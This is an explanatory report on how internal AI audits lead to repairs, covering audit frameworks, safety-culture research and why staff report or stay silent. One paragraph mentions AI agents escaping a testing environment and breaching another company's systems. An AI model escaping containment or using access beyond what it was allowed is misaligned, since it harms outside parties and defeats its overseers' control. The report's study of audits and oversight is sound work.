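# Organisational Culture and Internal AI Audits: What Makes Firms Act on the Findings

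## Internal AI audits and the steps from finding to repair

In an internal AI audit, employees or contractors with access to inside information carry out a structured check of a firm's AI system, or of its controls over its AI systems, on the firm's behalf. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as standard practice in listed companies, financial firms and the public sector. Its use on AI is much newer. At the end of 2025 they found that frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, relied mostly on outside tests of particular abilities and on security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was systematically checking how these companies govern themselves.

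An audit does not itself fix the problems it finds. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four British regulators reported hearing from industry, academics and civil society that "there is sometimes insufficient action" after an audit, particularly because the people affected by a system have no means of redress. Those people are usually absent when a firm discusses the findings of an internal audit, so action depends on the staff and managers who are present.

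### What counts as an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum applied it to any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading a company's policies to inspecting its data and models. A narrower definition is more helpful here. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) describes auditing as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms.

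That comparison produces the audit finding, which the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines as a determination that a gap exists between the criteria (the desired state of whatever the auditor is checking) and its actual condition. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company's incident logs do not keep enough of the conversation around an incident, because routine deletion removes it before investigators can read it. The auditors rate the risk as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Management's response is subject to legal review and has a due date and an owner in information security.

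A model evaluation differs from an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluation might show how many hacking exercises a model can solve. An auditor would then ask whether the firm's rules permitted release at that score, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the result.

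The same goes for a red-team test, in which people play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave. Gomez and colleagues list red-team reports among the evidence that an internal auditor should examine, and they propose checking whether the engineers repaired the root cause or only blocked the particular prompts that the red team had used. Auditors can also run such tests themselves as part of an audit, but they still need a standard against which to judge the results.

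Gomez and colleagues sort internal audits by what they examine. Model-level audits check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's actual behaviour. System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who may approve a release and whether the firm followed its own procedure. Model-level findings become outdated fastest because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance-level findings last longest and cost least, but an auditor who reads only minutes and policies can easily miss that the technical controls do not work.

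An external audit is a check by a body outside the firm, with or without the firm's cooperation. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, distinguished external from internal audits mainly by access. Outsiders could query a finished system and see its outputs, while insiders could also see training data, intermediate models and how the team worked. The distinction is now less clear because some developers give outsiders more access on negotiated terms, though these can be restrictive. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance,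 could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

How much inside access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how far it could see into the audited model. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The experiments did not include documents and logs, which the researchers name as possible extensions. These records make up a large part of the extra access that internal auditors have over outsiders.

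Insiders have this access, but outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). There is some basis for this doubt. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Hiring contractors helps somewhat. The British bank Monzo, one of the cases in Gomez and colleagues, began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Audits done by contractors are still internal, because the contractors follow the firm's audit plan and report to its management and board.

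### A framework in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also wrote a procedure for internal audits that runs alongside product development and ends before launch. SMACTR is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they mean this as a recommendation. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

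In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product request and the firm's stated principles, and ask whom the system could hurt. They produce an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, but barely examine the system itself. For the photo booth, they foresee little harm beyond annoying or excluding customers. For the screening tool, a false alarm can break up a family, and a missed case can leave a child dead or injured.

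In the mapping stage, the auditors establish who built what. They map the people involved, diagram the development process, and interview engineers to learn how the work is really done. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail, so that the team can decide what to test first. At this stage the auditors start to see that the booth could do harm, because it may fail autistic customers or people whose culture has other norms about smiling for a photograph.

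The next stage is artifact collection, where "artifact" means a document. The auditors write a checklist of the records the project should have generated, then gather them. The two most important are the model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes a data set's contents and how they were collected. If a record is missing, the auditors can sometimes require the product team to write it. The booth's datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the data set belong to people aged 45 or under.

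During testing, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to trigger the failures on their list. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. The booth performs worse in these tests for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the consultancy's principle of non-discrimination.

In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles and write a mitigation plan together. The auditors keep all the audit's documentation in a design history file, a practice borrowed from makers of medical devices, and summarise it in a report. The consultancy could then approve the booth if the team retrains the model on more varied faces and lets customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. The screening tool may stall, or the firm may cancel it.

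Raji and colleagues admit several limits. They do not say how a firm should choose which systems to audit, and a firm that leaves out its riskiest product will have no findings about it. They also leave open what level of performance is acceptable. If a classifier works better for one group than for another, the framework does not tell engineers how small the gap must be, though Raji and colleagues hope the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, so an audit can become reputation management, and that in other industries internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

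A more important limit for this subject is that both clients are fictional, so the paper shows what auditors would produce but gives no evidence on whether a real firm would act on it. The last stage also ends with a plan, and none of the five stages is devoted to confirming that anyone carried it out. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require this confirmation. The final report must name the individuals responsible for each repair and give a planned date. Management must make the repair, and the auditors must confirm that it did. If the date passes without progress, the auditors must obtain an explanation, and the head of internal audit must judge whether senior management, "by delay or inaction", has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates.

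### Five steps from problem to repair

A firm internalises auditing when it makes audits part of how it decides, so that findings regularly lead to a reasoned decision and, where needed, a verified repair. For any single problem this takes five steps:

1. Someone finds the problem.
2. Someone reports it.
3. The report reaches a person with the authority to act.
4. That person accepts the problem for repair.
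5. The firm repairs it and checks that the repair works.

The chain adapts a model from safety research. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) summarises work that treats learning from an incident as a cycle of reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up, where a failure at any step affects the result. That cycle starts with a report because people usually notice an accident. A flaw in an AI system may go unnoticed, so the chain here starts one step earlier. It also treats getting the report to someone with authority as a separate step, which a firm can easily take for granted. Goode and colleagues observed a similar gap in accident research, where most studies of the cycle dealt with how to investigate incidents and few with how to design the measures that should follow, as though good analysis would automatically lead to improvement.

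A firm can be right to reject a finding, because the auditors may have misread the evidence or the repair may cost more than the risk justifies. A firm that rejects such a finding and states its reasons has still internalised the audit. The example below therefore counts only problems that warrant repair.

The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the five steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, each given that the steps before it succeeded. The share of problems that the firm ends up repairing is the product:

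0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15

| Step | Chance of success | Problems remaining, out of 1,000 | Repairs if this step alone never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.9 | 900 | 168 |
| Reported | 0.7 | 630 | 216 |
| Reaches someone with authority | 0.6 | 378 | 252 |
| Accepted for repair | 0.5 | 189 | 302 |
| Repaired and checked | 0.8 | 151 | 189 |

This firm finds 90% of its problems and repairs about 15% of the total. Perfect detection would raise the share repaired only to about 17%, while raising the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it to about 24%. Improving a step from *p* to *q* multiplies the final result by *q*/*p*, so perfecting a step that works half the time doubles the result, while perfecting one that works nine times in ten adds only a ninth.

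Detection still matters. If a firm found only a fifth of its problems and the other steps stayed the same, it would repair about 3% of the total, and better testing would help more than any other improvement. The example also treats all problems as equally serious, but a firm that repairs the 15 most dangerous of its 100 problems is safer than one that repairs the 15 easiest.

A more serious limit is that the example changes one step while holding the others fixed, whereas in a real firm the steps influence one another. Staff who see findings ignored report fewer of them, and if this lowered the chance of reporting from 0.7 to 0.5, the firm would repair about 11% of its problems instead of 15%. Conversely, if the firm accepted 80% of the findings that reached a decision-maker, and staff responded by reporting 80% of what they found, repairs would rise to about 28%, more than the change in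 acceptance would achieve alone. Better tests produce more findings, but if the engineers have no more time to deal with them, managers will accept a smaller share. A fall from 50% to 45% is enough to cancel the whole gain from perfect detection.

Hospitals offer some evidence for the first of these effects. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* studied healthcare staff who file incident reports, and 52 respondents described shortcomings in how reports are handled afterwards. The most common complaint, made in 19 of the 65 coded comments, was that reporting rarely leads to concrete change. Another 12 comments concerned a lack of feedback. "Even if you make a report, it will not affect your work," one respondent wrote. These complaints show discouragement, which could plausibly lead staff to stop reporting, but they do not show whether the number of reports fell.

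Safety culture and decoupling, two ideas from the study of organisations, help explain why these chances differ so much between firms with similar procedures. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. Mökander argues that AI audits must consider it because most accidents with engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than component failure. Decoupling is a lasting gap between formal policies and daily practice. For example, Gomez and colleagues recount that the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017.

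## What safety culture means and how well it predicts accidents

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiries into the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its report on the accident later that year. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) recounts that INSAG wanted plants to supplement their formal procedures with "a nuclear safety culture". American investigators had reached much the same view, without using the term, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they wrote that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems" and not "hardware problems".

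Investigators at first blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the operators, who had disabled safety systems to run a test. A later assessment, which the consultancy Aerossurance summarises in *Chernobyl*, was less harsh on them and suggests that the failure of culture began well above their level. The operators had put the reactor into a condition that almost guaranteed an accident, but they had broken no vital operating policies, because nobody had written any. The operating organisation had also not been told how dangerous this type of reactor was at low power.

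INSAG expanded the idea in 1988 (IAEA, 1998) and devoted a report to it three years later. *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), usually known as INSAG-4, defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The last part of the definition matters for audits because it lets attention vary with significance. A plant with a good safety culture can therefore leave a trivial finding until next year, provided that someone has judged it to be trivial.

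INSAG-4 sets out duties at three levels. Those who make policy must state that safety comes first and pay for it. Managers must define responsibilities, train and reward people accordingly, and arrange audits and reviews. Individuals should question what they are doing, work carefully and communicate.

Other industries adopted the term "safety culture" but defined it more loosely. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, states that no universal definition exists and lists several, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". This is a problem for auditors, who need a criterion before they can report a gap.

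### Culture and climate

The psychologist Dov Zohar found a way to measure part of safety culture before the term was in use. In *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 Israeli factories, and the factories' scores broadly agreed with safety inspectors' judgements of their safety programmes. Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about the priority their organisation gives to safety. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) describes it as employees' shared perceptions "at a particular moment in time". These perceptions can change within months, while culture changes more slowly.

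Frank Guldenmund's review *The Nature of Safety Culture* (2000) relates safety culture and safety climate using a three-layer model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. The core consists of basic assumptions that people have held for so long that they no longer notice them. The middle layer consists of the values and attitudes that people profess, which climate surveys measure. The outer layer consists of visible things such as procedures, posters and inspection reports.

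An AI firm, for example, might publish a policy of delaying unsafe releases (the outer layer), and its engineers might sincerely say in a survey that they support it (the middle layer). If everyone also assumes that launch dates never move, neither the policy nor the survey would reveal this. Almost all the statistical evidence on safety culture comes from studies of climate.

### Reason's and Westrum's schemes

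Two schemes from the 1990s and 2000s describe what makes a good safety culture. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that a safety culture is essentially an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know its current weaknesses. They can know these weaknesses only if staff report errors and near misses, and staff will report them only in a just culture, which does not punish honest mistakes. Reason added a flexible culture, in which whoever knows most about an urgent problem makes the decisions, and a learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and carries out the reforms they call for.

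These parts roughly match the steps from finding a flaw to repairing it. If a firm's engineers report every flaw but its managers repair none of them, the firm has a reporting culture but not a learning culture.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they treat information, especially bad news. The table is based on *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004).

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
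|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained to bring it |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Apply the rules | Inquire into causes |
| New ideas | Crushed | Treated as a problem | Put into practice |

Westrum also listed six ways an organisation can respond to a warning, and they describe responses to audit findings well. In a fictional example from Raji and colleagues, a photo booth performed worse for some under-represented groups. Managers could silence the auditor (suppression), keep the auditor but stop inviting them to meetings (encapsulation), or play the result down in a statement (public relations). They could also retrain the booth's model (local fix), check every product that uses the same photographs (global fix), or ask why the team had chosen a skewed data set (inquiry). A corrective action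 log could show the finding as closed after the local fix, even if the same flaw remained in five other products.

Both schemes are ways of sorting observations, and neither came from a statistical test. One firm may contain several types, such as a generative research group and a bureaucratic product division. Software researchers have since turned Westrum's typology into a questionnaire. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams that scored as more generative delivered software faster and more reliably, though the same respondents rated both culture and performance.

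### How closely survey scores track accidents

The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, pooled 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour, accidents and injuries at work. Of the factors it examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. The average correlation was −0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect one, with accidents falling as climate scores rise. This figure comes from only six studies and includes a correction for unreliable measurement that makes the correlation stronger.

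Other meta-analyses found smaller figures. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injury rate across 11 studies. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.22 in studies that counted accidents before the climate survey and −0.35 in studies that counted them afterwards.

In *Safety at Work* (2011), Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues examined why climate might matter by pooling 203 samples with 186,440 workers and testing two routes to accidents. In the first, hazards and heavy demands exhaust people, who then work less safely. In the second, support, knowledge and autonomy make people more engaged, which leads them to work more safely. In every industry compared, a supportive environment, which includes safety climate, explained more of the differences in safety than any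 other resource. The first route shows why culture shouldn't be treated as a matter of values alone, since a team that cares about safety but has no time will still make mistakes.

Morrow and colleagues studied the safety of nuclear plants rather than injuries. Two of them worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the third for the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer an online survey, and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the US. Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with 11 performance indicators from 2010 and 2011.

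The overall culture score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 indicators in 2010 and seven in 2011. All 13 correlations were in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result across 22 such comparisons, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance, although individual results could be.

| Source | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
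| Christian and colleagues | Group climate and accidents or injuries | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Organisational climate and injury rates | −0.24 |
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | −0.35 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Culture score and emergency or other unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 in 2010, −0.27 in 2011 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Culture score and inspection findings of poor problem identification and resolution | −0.37 in 2010, −0.27 in 2011 |
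| Morrow and colleagues | Culture score and workplace accident rate | 0.01 in 2010, −0.25 in 2011 (neither significant) |

The result on problem identification and resolution is the most directly relevant to audits. NRC inspectors recorded findings in this category when a plant had failed to notice its problems or deal with them properly, and plants with lower culture scores had more of these findings. The link is partly circular because the NRC designed the category to pick up problems related to culture. Unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities in the plant's systems also correlated with the survey scores in both years, without this circularity.

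### What a correlation of this size means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For a correlation of −0.37, that share is about 14%. The other 86% is due to other factors, including the age of the plant and luck.

A comparison of two sites may be easier to picture. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the site with the better culture score also has the better safety record is

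1/2 + arcsin(|*r*|)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For a correlation of −0.37 this comes to about 62%, against 50% for a coin toss. Counts of rare events do not follow a bell curve closely, so the figure is only approximate.

Suppose a regulator sends extra inspectors to the quarter of sites with the lowest climate scores. Under the same assumption, about 42% of those sites would also be in the worst quarter for accidents if the correlation is −0.39, and about 35% if it is −0.24, compared with 25% if the regulator chose sites at random. Even with the stronger correlation, the regulator would miss more than half of the worst sites. Climate scores are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but a good score is weak evidence that any particular firm is safe.

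Even these figures may overstate the effect of culture on safety. In many of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled, including a survey of 16,446 Australian employees, the same workers reported both the climate and the outcome. A worker who dislikes the employer may answer negatively about both, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other.

Accidents can also change the climate, because workers who have just seen a colleague hurt have good reason to think less of management. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Clarke, by contrast, found a stronger correlation when accidents were measured after climate, but only six studies measured them in that order. Morrow and colleagues also cite a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, in which safe behaviour predicted the next year's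 accident rate but the group's climate did not. Climate appeared to affect accidents indirectly, by raising workers' motivation to behave safely.

A third factor may drive both culture scores and shutdowns. A well-funded plant with experienced managers could score well on culture and have few shutdowns, even if the culture contributed little. Morrow and colleagues state that a single survey cannot establish cause.

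The nuclear figures could be too low, because a narrow range of cultures tends to shrink correlations. All 63 sites work under the same regulator and share a training and inspection system, so their cultures probably differ less than those of firms in an unregulated industry. Measuring the size of this effect would require surveying a more varied set of firms.

The evidence is weakest for disasters. Meltdowns and refinery explosions are too rare to study this way, so researchers use injuries or minor plant events instead, and the two can give quite different results. The workplace accident rate was the only one of the 11 nuclear indicators with no significant link to the overall culture score in either year. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.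 An AI firm that wanted to run a similar study would need to choose carefully which minor events to count. It could, for example, count releases that went ahead with an overdue audit finding.

### Whether culture can prevent disasters

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any safety culture could be good enough to prevent serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow identified two features that make some technologies dangerous whoever runs them. The first is interactive complexity, where failures in different parts combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, and operators reduced the flow of cooling water because they believed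 the reactor had too much. Perrow concluded that systems with both features will sooner or later have a serious accident, and that extra safeguards can increase the danger by adding complexity.

Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on their staff. Because the systems are complex, staff on the spot need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling means they must also be drilled to obey a central plan.

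Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, doubted this because they had watched organisations manage both. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, where serious accidents were much rarer than expected given the hazards. On a carrier, the formal hierarchy governed routine work, but authority shifted to the most experienced people when the pace rose, and even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could halt a landing. Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, attributed this to culture. He argued that people who share assumptions will act consistently without waiting for orders, so an organisation can have both central control and local freedom. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of these "high-reliability organisations", which include treating small failures as symptoms of larger ones and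 deferring to expertise rather than rank.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US military's record with nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the record therefore seemed to favour high-reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators reported a launch from Cuba because someone was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. He also found that units had often hidden or played down such events to avoid blame, so the organisation learned less from them than high-reliability theory predicted. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that these organisations were free of accidents, only that they performed better than existing theory could explain.

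Neither theory is easy to refute. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Perrow's defenders can always respond to a decade without accidents by saying that the accident has not happened yet. The nuclear survey does not settle the matter, because it shows fewer minor events at plants with better scores, while Perrow's claim is about rare catastrophes.

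Both sides would want auditors to take small anomalies seriously, but they disagree about the remedy. Perrow's argument implies that for some findings no amount of diligence will be enough, and that the firm should simplify the system or stop running it.

### Culture as an explanation after the event

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of the sociological literature, the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey objected to the whole vocabulary of safety culture. She observed that such talk had spread rapidly and that much of it treated culture as a set of attitudes managers could install in workers. Explaining accidents this way draws attention away from who has power and who sets the budget, and it can lead to blaming the people at the bottom of the organisation.

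Linking accidents to safety culture also carries a risk of hindsight bias. Morrow and colleagues list five disasters between 2005 and 2011 in which investigators named safety culture as a contributing cause, including the Texas City refinery explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. But investigators rarely examine organisations that have not had an accident. If they did, they might well find ignored warnings and postponed repairs there too, and "poor safety culture" would then describe ordinary organisations as much as those that fail.

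The nuclear survey partly answers the objection about hindsight, because respondents answered in 2010 and could not have been influenced by the 2011 results. The same data give some support to Silbey's argument about power. Scores for management's commitment to safety correlated significantly with the indicators in 13 of 22 comparisons, while scores for workers' sense of personal responsibility did so in only four. The second number is low partly because nearly everyone claimed to be responsible. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, which left little variation to correlate with the indicators.

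### How internal auditors assess culture

Auditors cannot inspect a firm's shared assumptions directly, so in a culture audit they survey staff, interview them in confidence, sit in on meetings where people make decisions, and read the records of past decisions. They then look for disagreement between these sources. If a firm's policy requires a written reply to every safety objection, auditors can use that policy as the criterion and check how many objections received a reply in the last 20 release decisions.

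Auditors should select survey respondents at random, so that managers cannot choose them, and keep answers anonymous, so that respondents can be frank. The personal responsibility result suggests asking about the organisation ("safety takes priority over production here") rather than the respondent's own virtues. Because culture is by definition shared, auditors should also check that members of a group broadly agree before averaging their answers. If half a team answers 7 and the other half answers 1, the average of 4 reflects nobody's experience. Morrow and colleagues ran such a check before treating each site's average as a property of the site.

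Morrow and colleagues point out that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one, so this research does not give auditors a pass mark. Auditors can more easily defend comparing a team with other teams, or with itself a year earlier.

The NRC has used another method that relies on inspection findings instead of opinions. When inspectors record a deficiency at a plant, they can label its main underlying cause. For example, they might label a maintenance job done without an approved work order as poor control of work. Under the rules at the time of the study, four or more findings with the same label within 12 months counted as a theme. If the NRC also doubted the plant's efforts to deal with the theme, it opened a "substantive cross-cutting issue", which applied to the whole plant.

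Internal auditors at an AI firm could do the same with findings they already have. Suppose that in one year they find a shortened red-team test, a missing model card, an unreviewed change to a safety filter and an overdue repair, all in different products. Taken separately, these are four modest findings with four owners. If each happened because a launch date took priority, they are evidence about the firm's culture, and someone senior enough to move launch dates should own them.

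Auditors have less evidence to guide them when they recommend changes to a safety culture. In a review for the NRC of attempts to make such changes, PNNL, a US government laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen safety cultures. It is also almost impossible to verify that a firm has followed a recommendation to "improve the safety culture". Auditors can check a more specific one, such as recording the reason whenever a manager overrules a safety objection.

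### What outsiders have measured at AI firms

The best-known public comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose newest edition appeared in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, without fixed weights for the indicators.

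The domain closest to culture is governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure, whistleblowing policy and reporting culture. The institute separately scored the whistleblowing policies against 29 criteria.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
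| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

A low policy score can mean a poor policy or an unpublished one, because the institute gave no points where it had no information. None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for instance by tracking the outcomes of reports, though some may do this privately.

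One indicator covers reporting culture, with evidence that includes known whistleblowing cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaks, and resignations over safety. The reviewers judged that the record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their written policies. For Meta, they cited its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had published a memoir. This is useful evidence of decoupling, but it comes from disputes that became public.

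A company with no public disputes is harder to judge. The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Staff may have had nothing to complain about, or they may have been afraid to speak. Journalists may also pay less attention to these companies.

The grades have other weaknesses. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on documents "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Some indicators also reflect the institute's own agenda. Companies receive credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a call it organised to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe.

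The institute's criteria for good practice include an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on reporting culture at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contains no such survey. The institute sent its questionnaire to the companies, so the answers on whistleblowing are official accounts of policy. Morrow and colleagues, by contrast, could compare answers from an average of 46 people at each nuclear site with a regulator's inspection records.

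## Why staff report problems or keep quiet

An employee who notices a flaw in an AI system may keep quiet because reporting it seems dangerous or pointless. Management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken distinguished these two beliefs in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They argued that both spread as colleagues compare experiences, so people can hold them without ever having raised a concern. They attributed much of this silence to managers who dislike criticism and assume they know best.

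That paper was theoretical. Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear of seeming a troublemaker, and about a quarter said speaking up would have done no good. The sample is small, but it suggests both beliefs are common in ordinary offices.

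### When speaking up is worth the cost

A simple rule combines the two beliefs. A person speaks up when

*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the firm acts on the report, *B* is what the repair is worth to that person, and *c* is the expected personal cost of reporting. *B* includes whatever value the person places on protecting strangers. *C* runs from an hour of paperwork to the loss of a career, with each outcome weighted by its likelihood.

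Suppose *B* is 100 and *c* is 20. The employee will report a problem only if *p* exceeds 0.2. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows two engineers who both stay silent.

| | *p* | *p* × *B* | *c* | Result | If the firm halves *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened engineer | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | Silent | Speaks up (50 against 30) |
| Discouraged engineer | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Silent | Still silent (10 against 10) |

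An anonymous hotline might halve the risk of reporting, which would bring in reports from engineers who are afraid to speak up. Engineers who are discouraged because they think reporting changes nothing would still keep quiet until they saw the firm fix something. A firm that assumes all silence comes from fear may therefore put its effort into confidentiality and receive few additional reports.

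The rule also shows how ignored findings reduce later reports. Suppose staff estimate *p* from the firm's record, and the firm has acted on three of the last ten reports. Their estimate is 0.3, above the threshold of 0.2, so they keep reporting. If the firm ignores the next five reports, the estimate falls to three in 15, or 0.2, which is no longer above the threshold, so they stop. The hospital staff who complained that incident reports rarely led to change were describing a low *p*.

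Silence of this kind can last after its cause has gone. A new manager who is willing to repair every flaw receives no reports, so staff never learn that the manager would act on them. The manager may even take the silence as a sign that the systems are sound. An internal audit can end the silence because auditors can find problems without waiting for staff to report them. If the firm repairs one problem the auditors find and tells the staff, the record becomes four in 16, and *p* is back above the threshold.

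People do not really calculate whether speaking up is worthwhile. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) found that many employees follow unspoken rules, such as never embarrassing the boss in public or never raising a problem without solid data. Someone who holds such a rule may keep quiet even under a manager who welcomes bad news. Simply weighing harm against benefit also leaves out timing. The harm from speaking up usually comes soon and falls on one person, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to others, which probably makes people more reluctant than that comparison would suggest.

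### Psychological safety and recorded errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), by the Harvard researcher Edmondson, provides some of the best-known evidence on this subject. It covers eight nursing units in two hospitals. Investigators counted drug errors over six months from patient records and staff reports, and nurses completed a survey about their unit's leadership and teamwork. Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. The highest recorded error rate was about ten times the lowest.

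A research assistant who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey scores then observed the units and interviewed the nurses. He ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better-led units were probably not making more mistakes but were more willing to reveal them. The study could not prove this, because it covered only eight units and nobody could count the undetected errors. Units with sicker patients also give more drugs, so they have more chances to make errors.

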